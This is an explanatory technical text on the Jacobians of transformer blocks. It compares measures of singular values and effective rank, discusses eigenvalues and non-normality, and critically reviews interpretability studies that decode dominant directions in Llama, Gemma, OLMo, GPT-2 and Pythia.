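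Patrawala and colleagues report an error of around 5% for |α| < 0.1 across 46 Jacobians, randomly selected from cases in which a layer partly counteracted the preceding one. The listed test values run from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Only zero satisfies |α| < 0.1, and the error is undefined there, so the 5% probably describes the values at or near ±0.1. With an exact Jacobian and no rounding, halving α should halve the error. If the error stayed at 5% for much smaller |α|, the cause would have to be numerical error or a mismatch between the Jacobian and the layer.

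Their Jacobian leaves out the skip connection, and this also affects the error percentage. If a layer's response is half as long as Δ and perpendicular to it, a 5% error in the response is only a 2.2% error in the total change to the stream. The test also covered only one direction per token and stopped at ±0.5, so it does not establish that the Jacobian can predict the effect of removing the preceding layer's contribution altogether.

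## Measuring singular values, effective rank and eigenvalues

A study of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 texts produces about 131 million singular values, so researchers summarise each Jacobian with a few numbers. Several of these numbers estimate how many directions matter, and two estimates for the same matrix can differ by a factor of more than forty.

### Summarising the singular values

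Suppose a Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Write pₖ for the k-th squared singular value as a share of the total:

pₖ = σₖ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

On average, the k-th output direction accounts for a share pₖ of the squared response to a random change. Here the squared singular values add up to 199, so p₁ is 0.503 and every other share is 0.005.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
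|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | σ₁ | 10 |
| Condition number | σ₁ divided by the smallest singular value | 10 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …) | 3.9 |
| Effective rank | exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …) | 19.7 |
| Effective rank from unsquared values | The same formula with pₖ = σₖ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 88 |

The stable rank depends only on the leading share, so it would still be 2.0 if a single direction, instead of 99, held the other half of the total. The participation ratio squares each share, so the 99 small directions add little. The effective rank gives small shares more weight. Computing it from unsquared singular values gives a still higher result, because the leading value is then 10 times as large as each of the others instead of 100 times.

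If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all four rank measures equal r. Otherwise the stable rank is the lowest, followed by the participation ratio, the effective rank, and the effective rank computed from unsquared singular values. None can exceed the ordinary rank, which counts the non-zero singular values, and multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change any of them.

Papers use "effective rank" for different quantities. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), defined it with unsquared singular values, and Everett follows that definition. Fernando and Guitchounts square the values first. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, point out that "effective rank" is also used to mean stable rank. Three papers could therefore report effective ranks of 2, 20 and 88 for the same matrix, so comparing figures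 from different papers requires knowing which formula each one used.

The condition number is the ratio between the block's strongest and weakest responses. If one of the 99 singular values fell from 1 to 0.00001, the condition number would rise from 10 to a million, while the effective rank would fall only from 19.7 to 19.3. A single direction that the block shrinks almost to zero can therefore make the condition number huge.

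Leaving out small singular values can also change the effective rank. In the example, using only the ten largest would lower it from 19.7 to 1.6. The stable rank can be computed from the leading values and the Frobenius norm, but the effective rank requires the whole spectrum or a good estimate of the missing part.

### Rank with and without the skip connection

If a block in a 100-dimensional residual stream responds only to one direction, the unit vector v, and writes back along v with a gain of 9, the Jacobian of its update is R = 9vvᵀ. The Jacobian of the full block, including the residual connection, is J = I + R, which has a singular value of 10 along v and 1 in every other direction. The effective rank is 1 for R and 19.7 for J.

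J's rank also depends on the size of R, even when the directions in R stay the same:

| Gain of R along v | Effective rank of R | Effective rank of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 97.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 19.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 2.1 |

J's effective rank can therefore fall during training because the block writes larger updates, even if it uses the same number of directions. Computing the effective rank of R as well shows whether the number of directions has changed.

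The stable rank of the block can't be calculated from the stable ranks of its sublayers. The block's Jacobian is a product, (I + M)(I + A), and Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum, even though the ordinary rank stays the same. They also show that the stable rank of a sum can exceed the sum of the stable ranks, so the total for the individual attention heads isn't an upper bound for the whole sublayer.

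### Condition numbers and ranks in trained blocks

Fernando and Guitchounts provide the most detailed spectra of single blocks in large language models, computed on isolated copies of blocks from Llama, OLMo and Gemma. For OLMo, they used checkpoints from step 0 (random weights), step 471,000 and step 1,413,814 (the end of pretraining). The step 0 spectra show which properties are present before training.

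They computed the condition number separately for each sample and took the median. In Llama, it was high at both ends of the network:

| Llama layers | Typical condition number |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | About 10⁶ |
| 5–19 | 10² to 10³ |
| 20–31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ |

In the trained models, the largest singular value changed comparatively little across the middle and late layers. The smallest one fell sharply at both ends of the network, which caused most of the U-shape. The late layers therefore have high condition numbers because they shrink at least one direction almost to zero, not because they amplify changes more. This shrinking happens when the block's response nearly cancels the change that the skip connection carries forward.

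A condition number of a million is also less remarkable in a matrix this large than in a small one. A random Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows and columns typically has a condition number of around 15,000. The measured values are still well above that, although rounding error may affect the highest ones.

Fernando and Guitchounts report an effective rank of about 436 for Llama's last block. The effective rank of untrained OLMo's last block is about 4,006 out of a possible 4,096. The difference suggests that training concentrates a block's response in about a tenth as many directions, but there are reasons to doubt this.

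The two figures appear to come from different calculations. According to the paper's notes on its spectra, the Llama calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, while the calculation for OLMo's last block used all 4,096. With 512 values, the effective rank cannot exceed 512, so even a block that did nothing (J = I) would score 512 instead of 4,096. Llama's 436 is 85% of this limit, so the 512 values are fairly even, and the 3,584 omitted values may well make up a large part of the total.

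The paper's participation ratios also show that a limit of 512 would be too low for some blocks. They range from 9 to 1,860 for single layers, and the effective rank is never lower than the participation ratio, so some Jacobians must have an effective rank of at least 1,860. The range doesn't show which layer or model had the highest value, so it can't be used to correct the figure for Llama's last block.

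The untrained block's effective rank of 4,006 mostly reflects the skip connection. A random R with independent entries would lower J's effective rank from 4,096 to 4,006 with a Frobenius norm only about 15% of the identity's. A high effective rank is therefore expected if the untrained block hardly changes the stream, whatever the rank of R. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so a full decomposition of the last block of trained OLMo would be a better comparison.

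The evidence that training reduces rank is firmer for many layers acting in sequence. In OLMo, the effective rank of the product of all 32 layers' Jacobians fell from about 326 to about 42, and the truncated calculation applies at both checkpoints. A product can have low rank even if none of its factors does, so this result doesn't establish whether training reduces the rank of a single block.

### Eigenvalues and non-normality

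Singular values measure how much a block stretches or shrinks a change to its input. Eigenvalues describe the changes that keep their direction. If Jw = λw, the block multiplies the change w by λ. We can compare the direction of a change before and after a transformer block because the block's input and output are both states of the same residual stream.

The two kinds of value can give very different impressions. Take the matrix

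J = [[1, 3], [0, 1]]

whose rows are (1, 3) and (0, 1). Both eigenvalues are 1, which might suggest that J leaves the size of changes alone. But its singular values are 3.30 and 0.30. The change (0, 1) becomes (3, 1), which is more than three times as long. J preserves the second coordinate but also copies three times its value into the first.

The eigenvalues miss this because J is non-normal. A matrix is normal if JJᵀ = JᵀJ, and its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Symmetric matrices and rotations are both normal. The Schur decomposition shows what a non-normal matrix has in addition to its eigenvalues:

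J = Q(Λ + N)Q\*

Here Q is a change to perpendicular, possibly complex, coordinates, and Q\* reverses it. Λ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues of J, while N has non-zero entries only above the diagonal. N is zero if and only if J is normal. In the example, J is already in this form, and the only non-zero entry of N is 3. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) describes N as a hidden feedforward network, because each coordinate influences only those on one side of it.

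*Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) points out that two matrices with the same eigenvalues behave alike in the long run but can differ greatly in the short run. Long-run behaviour matters in a recurrent network because it applies the same matrix repeatedly, whereas a standard transformer applies each block once and the next block has different weights. For a single block, singular values are therefore a better guide than eigenvalues to how much a change grows.

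Eigenvalues can still show whether a block tends to reinforce or oppose changes. Fernando and Guitchounts found that only 17–30% of J's eigenvalues in Llama's middle layers had a magnitude above 1. Each eigenvalue of J is 1 + μ, where μ is an eigenvalue of R, so its magnitude can be below 1 only if μ has a negative real part. At least 70% of R's eigenvalues therefore had a negative real part, so the response tended to oppose the change along most eigenvectors. This fits Patrawala and colleagues' finding that layers often counteract the preceding layer.

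The percentage is uncertain because another passage in the paper gives a range of 33–61% for single layers. In addition, the eigenvalues were computed from each layer's mean Jacobian, and the eigenvalues of an average matrix can differ from those of every matrix in the average.

### Two measures of non-normality

The first measure is the Henrici departure, which is the Frobenius norm of N divided by that of J. It is zero for a normal matrix and approaches one when N accounts for almost all of J's norm. In the example, it is 3/√11, or 0.90. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama it fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones.

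The fall in J's departure from normality, from 0.91 to 0.47, seems to reflect the skip connection more than the block's own computation. Subtracting the identity from J to get R lowers every eigenvalue by 1 but leaves N unchanged. R's departure is therefore J's departure divided by the ratio of R's Frobenius norm to J's. That ratio fell from 0.963 to 0.518 over roughly the same layers. If the figures at each end refer to the same layers, R's departure was about 0.94 (0.91/0.963) in the early layers and 0.91 (0.47/0.518) in the late ones, so R remained almost as non-normal. R was also more non-normal than a large random Gaussian matrix, which has a departure of about 0.71.

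The other measure is the overlap of the mean Jacobian's 64 leading input and output directions, which Fernando and Guitchounts call self-alignment:

self-alignment = ‖V₆₄ᵀU₆₄‖²_F/64

The columns of V₆₄ and U₆₄ are the input and output directions. The value is 0 if every output direction is perpendicular to every input direction, 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, and 64/d on average for unrelated subspaces.

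In Llama, J's self-alignment rises with depth while R's stays low, and a model in two dimensions shows how the skip connection can cause this. Replace the 3 in the example with a number c, and use one leading direction instead of 64:

| c | R's share of J's Frobenius norm | Self-alignment of R | Self-alignment of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.98 |

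R maps the second coordinate to the first, so its input and output directions are orthogonal. As R shrinks, J approaches the identity and J's self-alignment approaches 1, even though R remains just as non-normal.

### What training changes

The untrained OLMo network shows how much of this pattern the architecture can produce without training. The table gives J's average self-alignment in three groups of layers, which are 0–4, 5–19 and 20–31 for the 32-layer models. For Gemma, which has 42 layers, the boundaries are at layers 8 and 28.

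| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| OLMo, end of pretraining | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.016 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.016 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.025 |

Fernando and Guitchounts's OLMo results support the claim that architecture and training both contribute to the gradient from non-normal early layers to nearly symmetric late layers. Self-alignment already rises with depth in the untrained network, from 0.64 to 0.98, and training lowers it throughout, most of all in the middle layers. They also make this claim in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they say that the gradient is learned rather than architectural, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

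The first untrained layer has a self-alignment of 0.016, exactly the chance level. This is probably because the embeddings entering the first block have small norms, which makes the sublayers' Jacobians so large that R dominates J even with random weights. The stream entering later blocks has a larger norm, and the identity dominates. In every layer after the first, the eigenvalues start in a tight cluster around 1 and spread into a much wider cloud during training, which suggests that training makes R larger relative to the identity there. This change in size alone would explain some of the fall in self-alignment.

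Gemma's early layers are unusual because their self-alignment is below chance. The lowest value, in layer 9, is 0.0003, about 1/80 of the value for random subspaces. That layer's leading output directions are thus closer to orthogonal to its leading input directions than random subspaces would be, and a large random R would not produce this. The block may be writing its strongest responses where they will not affect the features it reads, but self-alignment alone cannot confirm this.

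Fernando and Guitchounts grouped the stream's coordinates into communities whose activations rise and fall together across texts, then tested how much of J they could reproduce from the average connections between communities. The communities reproduced J better than random groups of the same sizes in all 32 layers of untrained OLMo, and the advantage was larger there than in any trained model. Without this untrained baseline, readers could easily have mistaken the structure for something the model had learned.

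A related effect, however, appeared only with training. The study compared coordinates connected to many communities with coordinates connected mainly within one, using the length of each coordinate's column of J to measure how strongly the block responds to a change in it. At step 0 of OLMo's pretraining, the two groups did not differ significantly in any layer. By the end, the coordinates connected to many communities had significantly longer columns in 24 of 32 layers. The typical difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Gemma had more layers with the opposite pattern than with this one. Unlike the singular values, the result also depends on the choice of coordinates.

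### Do complex eigenvalues show rotation?

About 98% of the eigenvalues of each layer's mean Jacobian were complex. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret each conjugate pair as a spiral, which rotates small changes to the layer's input within a plane while stretching or shrinking them. They conclude that trained transformers pass information through rotations at every depth.

The pairing is not evidence of anything learned, because the complex eigenvalues of a real matrix always come in conjugate pairs. The 98% figure needs a comparison with matrices that have no learned structure. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994), in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?*, proved that an n × n matrix with independent Gaussian entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average when n is large. Even a 10 × 10 matrix has fewer than three on average. A more precise formula in the full paper adds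 one half to √(2n/π).

For Llama's width of n = 4,096, the formula gives about 52 real eigenvalues, so about 98.7% are complex. For Gemma's width of 2,560, 98.4% are complex. The trained models' 98% is therefore close to what random entries would produce. At Llama's size, 98% means about 80 real eigenvalues, compared with about 52 in a random matrix. The comparison does not depend much on the entries being Gaussian. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same growth rate for matrices whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

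Adding the skip connection does not change the proportion of complex eigenvalues, because it adds 1 to every eigenvalue and leaves the imaginary parts unchanged. A block could therefore have almost entirely complex eigenvalues and still hardly rotate anything. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −0.01) and (0.01, 1) has eigenvalues 1 ± 0.01i, but it turns every vector by only about 0.6 degrees. Fernando and Guitchounts would count both eigenvalues as complex, because their threshold was an imaginary part larger than 0.000001 in size.

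The high percentage of complex eigenvalues rules out symmetric Jacobians, whose eigenvalues are all real. The size of the eigenvalues' angles would be better evidence of rotation than the number of complex eigenvalues. Even the angles need careful interpretation in a non-normal matrix, because the planes in which the eigenvectors lie are generally not perpendicular, and a change in the input can grow or shrink for reasons that the eigenvalues don't show.

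Rotation and low self-alignment are different properties, though the paper also calls early layers with low self-alignment "near-pure rotators". A matrix can turn every vector by 90 degrees and still have a self-alignment of 1. One example rotates vectors by 90 degrees within each of two perpendicular planes and doubles lengths only in the first, so its two leading input directions and its two leading output directions both span that plane. Conversely, the matrix with rows (1, 30) and (0, 1) has a self-alignment of 0.004 but no complex eigenvalues.

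Low self-alignment means that a block's strongest responses point in different directions from the changes that cause them. Stretching a change along an input direction and then turning it towards an output direction can be called "rotation", but the word here applies to the factors in the singular value decomposition and doesn't require complex eigenvalues.

### Attention and MLP spectra

Vo and Tong, in *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers* (2025), analysed the two sublayers of GPT-2's blocks separately. They used sentences of at most 100 tokens from Tiny Shakespeare and differentiated with respect to the last token. Their Jacobians include normalisation but not the skip connection. Their main measure is the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. They call it the spectral radius, a term that normally means the largest eigenvalue magnitude.

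Across 600 samples, the spectral norm was high in the first and last of the 12 layers and typically between 15 and 45 in the others. Vo and Tong interpret this U-shape as three phases: feature extraction, refinement and preparation of the output. The spectral norm alone cannot show what a layer does with the features, and at least the first peak has a simpler explanation, which is that the residual stream vector entering GPT-2's first block is short.

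The last peak is harder to explain this way because Everett found that GPT-2's residual stream grows most in the final blocks, which should lower the gains there. Everett also found that the Frobenius norm of the MLP sublayer's Jacobian fell with depth. If the peak and this decline occur on the same inputs, the last MLP must concentrate its response in fewer directions. This is only a possibility, since the two studies used different texts and Everett's curves came from a single prompt.

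A sublayer can have a gain of 15 to 45 in one direction and still lengthen most changes by far less. Suppose a sublayer in GPT-2, where the stream has 768 dimensions, had one gain of 30 and 767 gains of 0.5. The average squared gain would be 1.42, so the response to a random change would typically be about 1.2 times as long as the change. To distinguish this case from one with hundreds of large gains, an analyst also needs the Frobenius norm or the stable rank.

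Vo and Tong measure concentration with the ratio σ₂/σ₁, which they call eigenvalue decay. They find higher values for attention than for the MLP and conclude that attention concentrates its response in fewer directions. But a higher ratio means that the second direction is closer in strength to the first. If the plotted values follow the definition, the conclusion should be reversed, and the MLP's response depends more on its leading direction.

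Even with the correct reading, we can infer little about the whole spectrum from two singular values. The matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a ratio of 0.1 and an effective rank of 19.7. A matrix with two singular values of 10 and 98 of zero has a ratio of 1 and an effective rank of 2. The first matrix responds to many more directions, even though its ratio makes it look more concentrated. The GPT-2 results therefore don't show which sublayer has the lower effective rank.

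Jaca and colleagues measured the sublayers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found the same qualitative results in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The MLP's spectral norm exceeded 1 in every layer, and its average squared gain did so in all but the first few. Both measures rose towards the end of the network. They call the average squared gain an average stretching factor, but because the gain is squared, a value of 4 corresponds to a typical doubling of length.

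These derivatives are with respect to the normalised input, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 and do not show whether the block expands changes to the residual stream.

When they changed a token's embedding slightly in their own experiment, the difference in the stream grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers, where the MLP's gains were largest. A high MLP gain is therefore a poor predictor of growth in the stream. However, the experiment followed the change through the whole network and does not identify which operation reduced it in each layer.

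For attention, Jaca and colleagues estimated the spectral norm over the full sequence and found that it also exceeded 1 in every layer. They attribute amplification beyond the strength of the value and output weights to changes in the attention weights, arguing that fixed attention weights only average the tokens. Averaging limits the change in any single output token, but the combined change across the sequence can still grow with the square root of the sequence length through the value path alone.

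They divided the entropy of each attention distribution by its maximum possible value and obtained ratios between 0.4 and 0.8 across heads and layers. For a token that can attend to 1,000 tokens, these ratios correspond to attending to effectively 16 to 250 tokens or so, by the same exponential-of-entropy formula that defines effective rank. Attention was therefore far from saturated, so the attention weights could generally respond to changes in the input, and the key and query paths could contribute to the Jacobian. Separating their contribution from that of the value path would require computing the spectral norm again with the attention weights frozen.

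## Interpreting the dominant directions

A gain of 30 means that a block responds strongly to some small change in its input, but it doesn't identify the change or the block's response. Analysts describe both in words by comparing the singular vectors with vectors whose meaning they already know.

### What a singular triple means

A singular triple is an input direction v, its gain σ and the matching output direction u. In a true Jacobian, it describes the response to a small change along v. It does not mean that v is present in the token's stream. In a pre-normalised sublayer, v can't be present. The true same-token Jacobian of the MLP sublayer, M, maps the sublayer's own input m to zero, leaving aside the small constant ε, so

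σ(v·m) = uᵀMm = 0

and every input direction with a non-zero gain is perpendicular to m. If v resembles the embedding of "bridge", the MLP would respond to a small move of the stream in that direction. This is no evidence that the stream currently represents a bridge.

A detached Jacobian applied to the input x reproduces the block's output, and each singular triple (σ, u, v) contributes σ(v·x)u to it. A triple with a gain σ of 10 contributes a vector of length 1 if v·x is 0.1, while a triple with a gain of 2 contributes a vector of length 6 if v·x is 3. Listing only the triples with the highest gain can therefore miss the ones that make up most of the output.

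### Naming the directions

Output directions are easier to interpret than input directions because the model's unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An analyst multiplies an output direction u by the final normalisation's learned scale and then by the unembedding, and lists the tokens whose scores rise and fall the most.

The resulting list describes u's direct effect on the prediction, through the skip connections. For the last block, this is the only effect. A direction written by an early block also feeds into every later block, and may change their outputs in ways unrelated to the listed words.

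To interpret an input direction v, Golden finds the input embeddings with the highest cosine similarity to it. This makes sense for a Jacobian that starts at the embeddings. The stream entering block 20 also contains the outputs of 20 earlier blocks, so its directions are less likely to match embeddings. It makes more sense to compare them with the output directions of earlier blocks and with directions that other methods have already linked to a concept.

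Whatever the comparison suggests, an analyst can check it against real text by running the model on many passages, computing v·x for every token, and reading the passages with the highest and lowest values. If "bridge" is a good name for v, passages about bridges should cluster at one end of the range. If v·x hardly varies between passages, the block's input rarely changes much in that direction, however high the gain.

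Any direction has eight closest tokens, so the decoded lists should be compared with lists from random directions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 stream dimensions. If the token vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for a random v would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07, so a match at that level means nothing. But related tokens such as "Bridge", "bridges" and "Bridges" point in similar directions, so a random direction near one of them can produce a list that looks coherent. A useful baseline is to decode a few hundred random directions in the same way and have someone judge all the lists without knowing which are which. Decoding the same layer's directions for an unrelated text is a stricter control, because it shows whether the words are specific to the text under study.

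### Decoding "The bridge out of Marin is the"

Marin is a county at the northern end of the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B continues this text with "Golden". The researcher Golden computed detached Jacobians from each input token's embedding to the output of each layer and decoded the three leading directions. For each of the first three of the eight input tokens, the table shows three of the eight tokens listed for the leading direction.

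| Layer | Start-of-text marker | "The" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | coli, gnu, ovny | olumn, reluct, regor | akra, izik, esteem |
| 16 | en, entre, lei | sole, pdev, xcf | bridge, bridges, toll |
| 19 | bridge, SF, exit | bridge, crossing, toll | bridge, Bridge, bridges |
| 23 | toll, San, Golden | toll, bridge, Golden | toll, bridge, span |
| 29 | only, Richmond, final | Golden, most, toll | last, final, Golden |

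Golden left out the layers before 13 because the decoded tokens were unintelligible. Words for bridges appear at about layer 15, followed by places around San Francisco and then by candidates for the next word. Golden compares the change to a phase transition.

Gemma 3 4B also predicts "Golden", and its lists are readable from layer 13. By layer 16, its leading direction for "bridge" includes "iconic" and "Golden". At layer 31, the last layer listed, "most" and "only" are still well ahead of "Golden" in the leading directions for the start-of-text marker and "The".

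In a Qwen 3 model that predicts "only", the leading directions become clearly readable at about layer 25. The leading direction for "The" then gives "largest", "most" and "first", and by layer 33 "only" has moved to the top. Between these layers, the direction for "out" gives "exit" and "highway". The model's size is uncertain because the paper labels it Qwen 3 14B, while an earlier version by Golden attributes the same lists to Qwen 3 8B.

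The dominant directions in early layers may be meaningful even when the unembedding doesn't map them to readable tokens. The unembedding is suited to the residual stream at the end of the model, and a direction can affect the next few blocks without resembling any token's output vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, Golden found that the two leading directions of the first ten layers had almost no overlap with those of the last layer, and that the overlap began to grow at layer 11. This is consistent with the early layers representing information in directions that don't align with the unembedding's token vectors.

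A word in one token's column of the table is not evidence that this token supplied the meaning. The start-of-text marker is the same for every text, yet its leading direction at layer 19 decodes to "bridge", "SF" and "exit". The frozen attention weights, gates and divisors all depend on the whole text, so they carry information about the other words into the marker's matrix.

All of these matrices start at the input embeddings, so the entry for layer 19 covers the first twenty blocks. Golden also separated out the mappings to the outputs of individual attention and MLP modules, but reported only their stable rank and no decoded words. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of these mappings falls with depth, apart from a slight rise in layer 3, whereas the stable rank of a single layer's own mapping peaks near the end of the network. The cumulative mapping can thus narrow to a few directions while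 a late block still responds to many.

Golden also decoded the directions for 100 short phrases in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B, this time for the mapping through the whole model. For 21 phrases, the leading direction in both models decoded to common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see", while the second and third directions were more varied. In Qwen, 38 phrases had relevant words from other languages, including a list of Chinese words for smells after "The fresh bread smelled". For 33 phrases, the directions decoded mostly to word fragments such as "-ing" and "-ness".

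These counts have no random baseline, and the lower directions may contribute little. For the first token, the average stable rank was 1.06 in Llama and 1.01 in Qwen. At a stable rank of 1.06, the second gain is at most about a quarter of the first, and at 1.01 it is at most a tenth. Even a striking list from the second direction may therefore describe only a small part of what the model computes from that token.

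### Signs, close gains and overlapping features

Software can return v and u with both signs flipped, which affects how a direction is named. If u raises the score of "bridge" and lowers that of "river", −u does the reverse, so a list of only the highest-scoring tokens would be completely different. An analyst should check both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens before calling a direction unreadable. For a detached Jacobian, choosing the sign that makes v·x positive ensures that u points in the direction the model actually wrote. A true Jacobian has no preferred sign, because the input could change in either direction.

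Individual directions also become unreliable when their gains are close. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1.98) has its input directions along the coordinate axes. Changing its off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 turns both input directions by 22.5 degrees. If the second gain were 1 instead of 1.98, the same change would turn them by about 0.6 degrees. When two gains are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is equally valid.

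If one direction writes "highway" and another writes "toll" with almost the same gain, slightly different texts, or even rounding, could produce one list of decoded words that mixes the two topics and another that contrasts them. The plane containing both directions is much more stable than either direction if the remaining gains are well below these two. Interpreting the plane as a whole is therefore safer, as is reporting the gains alongside any decoded words to show how well separated the gains are.

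A wide gap between gains does not guarantee that a singular vector matches a concept, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and concepts don't. Take two features of length one that point 60 degrees apart, and a block that turns the first into an output p₁ and the second into p₂, where p₁ and p₂ also have length one and are perpendicular. The difference between the features has length 1 and produces p₁ − p₂, which has length 1.41. Their sum has length 1.73 and produces p₁ + p₂, also of length 1.41. The singular value decomposition therefore gives

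| Input direction | Gain |
|---|---|
| First feature minus second feature | 1.41 |
| First feature plus second feature | 0.82 |

The block treats each feature separately, but neither direction is one of the features. Decoding the leading direction would suggest that the block computes a contrast.

Singular vectors sometimes align with features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* demonstrates this in a model where the features are directly observable, and proves that it occurs under a range of conditions. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLPs into perpendicular singular directions and finds several independent computations within a single component. Its test tasks include indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. These results make singular vectors a reasonable place to look for features, but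 each proposed match still needs its own evidence.

### Directions that real text rarely uses

The singular value decomposition treats a change of length one as equally large in every direction, and length depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream rotates the singular vectors with it, but rescaling some coordinates more than others changes which directions are dominant.

A trained model can contain such a rescaling without any effect on its behaviour. Suppose normalisation has a learned scale of (2, 1) and a neuron reads the scaled vector along (1, 1). If a programmer removed the scale and had the neuron read along (2, 1), the model would compute the same function, but the MLP's leading input direction, measured at the MLP's own input, would move from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45). Differentiating with respect to the stream avoids this particular ambiguity because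 both versions compute the same function of the stream.

A unit change in the residual stream may be common in one direction and very rare in another, so the leading input direction can be one along which activations never vary on ordinary text. To find which responses matter on real text, an analyst can weight each input direction by how much the activations vary along it.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the stream at the block's input, measured over many tokens. Its matrix square root Σ^{1/2} turns random changes that are equally large in all directions into changes with the same covariance as the activations. The analyst then decomposes

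JΣ^{1/2}

instead of J. The new gains measure the typical size of the response, and the new output directions are those along which the block's predicted output varies most. A right singular vector w of this matrix corresponds to the change Σ^{1/2}w in the stream.

In the toy block at a = b = 1, suppose that the two numbers in the stream nearly always move in opposite directions. The activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along (−0.6, 0.8) but only 0.01 along (0.8, 0.6). Then

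Σ^{1/2} has rows (0.0424, −0.0432) and (−0.0432, 0.0676)

JΣ^{1/2} has rows (0.0336, −0.0248) and (−0.0052, 0.0336)

and the singular values of the second matrix are 0.05 and 0.02.

| Input direction | Gain in J | Typical change | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The direction with the lower gain now ranks first because the activations vary ten times as much along it. The output direction to decode first also changes, from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6).

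Here the covariance and J share the same axes, so weighting only swaps the order of the directions. Weighting usually produces new directions. If the two numbers instead varied independently, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1, the leading input change would lie almost exactly along (0, 1) and the leading output direction would be (0.32, 0.95), neither of which is a singular vector of J.

The output directions and gains can be computed without a matrix square root. Let X be the matrix whose columns are n activation vectors with their mean subtracted. The product JX has the same output directions, and dividing its gains by √n gives the same gains.

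A covariance estimated from 1,000 vectors covers at most 999 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and gives the rest zero weight, even if activations on real text vary along them. A few coordinates with very large variance could also dominate the result.

The analyst has to decide which variation counts as typical. Covariance over a whole corpus reflects the differences between unrelated tokens, while covariance over one word in many contexts reflects the effect of context and may give different leading directions. Both kinds of variation can be much larger than the changes for which J is accurate, so the weighted gains are better for ranking directions than for predicting the size of a response.

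The unweighted directions are the right ones for studying attacks or deliberate edits to the residual stream, which can push it in directions that ordinary text never produces. The largest singular value of J then gives the worst-case amplification of a small change.

### Features in place of singular vectors

Another solution is to describe the Jacobian in terms of features learned from real activations, instead of perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such features and rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few of them, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions, weighted by those activities. Many SAE features correspond to a recognisable concept.

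An analyst could train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, then measure how each input feature affects each output feature. With ordinary SAEs, most active input features turn out to affect most active output features a little. Farnik and colleagues therefore train the two SAEs together and penalise these connections. Their Jacobian SAEs minimise

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) · Σ|Gᵢⱼ|

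Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, x̂ and ŷ are the SAEs' reconstructions, and MSE is the mean squared error. Gᵢⱼ is the derivative of output feature i's activation with respect to input feature j's activation, and the last term is the sum of these derivatives' absolute values. The number λ sets how much training favours a sparse G over accurate reconstruction. With λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary SAEs.

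For about 32,000 features on each side, G would have a billion entries for every token. Both SAEs keep only the k most active features for each token, however, and k is 32 in the main experiments. Only the 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries between active features can be non-zero, and they have a short formula:

G = E · W_out · diag(φ′(z)) · W_in · D

The columns of D are the decoder directions of the active input features, and the rows of E are the encoder directions of the active output features. The Jacobian between them is that of a plain MLP, without normalisation or the skip connection. In the example with two features 60 degrees apart, G would be the identity matrix if the output features were p₁ and p₂, so each input feature would affect exactly one output feature.

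Farnik and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. They measured sparsity as the share of the 1,024 entries whose absolute value exceeds a small threshold such as 0.01, averaged over 10 million tokens. Jacobian SAEs left far fewer large entries than ordinary SAEs. The penalty could have achieved this by shrinking every entry equally, so they also compared several norms of G. Most of the effect came from concentration in fewer entries, with only slight overall shrinkage.

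They then repeated the measurement on models with the same architecture but random weights. G was sparser in the trained models, by a fairly small margin with ordinary SAEs and a much larger one with Jacobian SAEs, so the penalty seems to depend on structure that only training creates. This comparison is stronger evidence of learned computation than a readable list of tokens, which has no such control.

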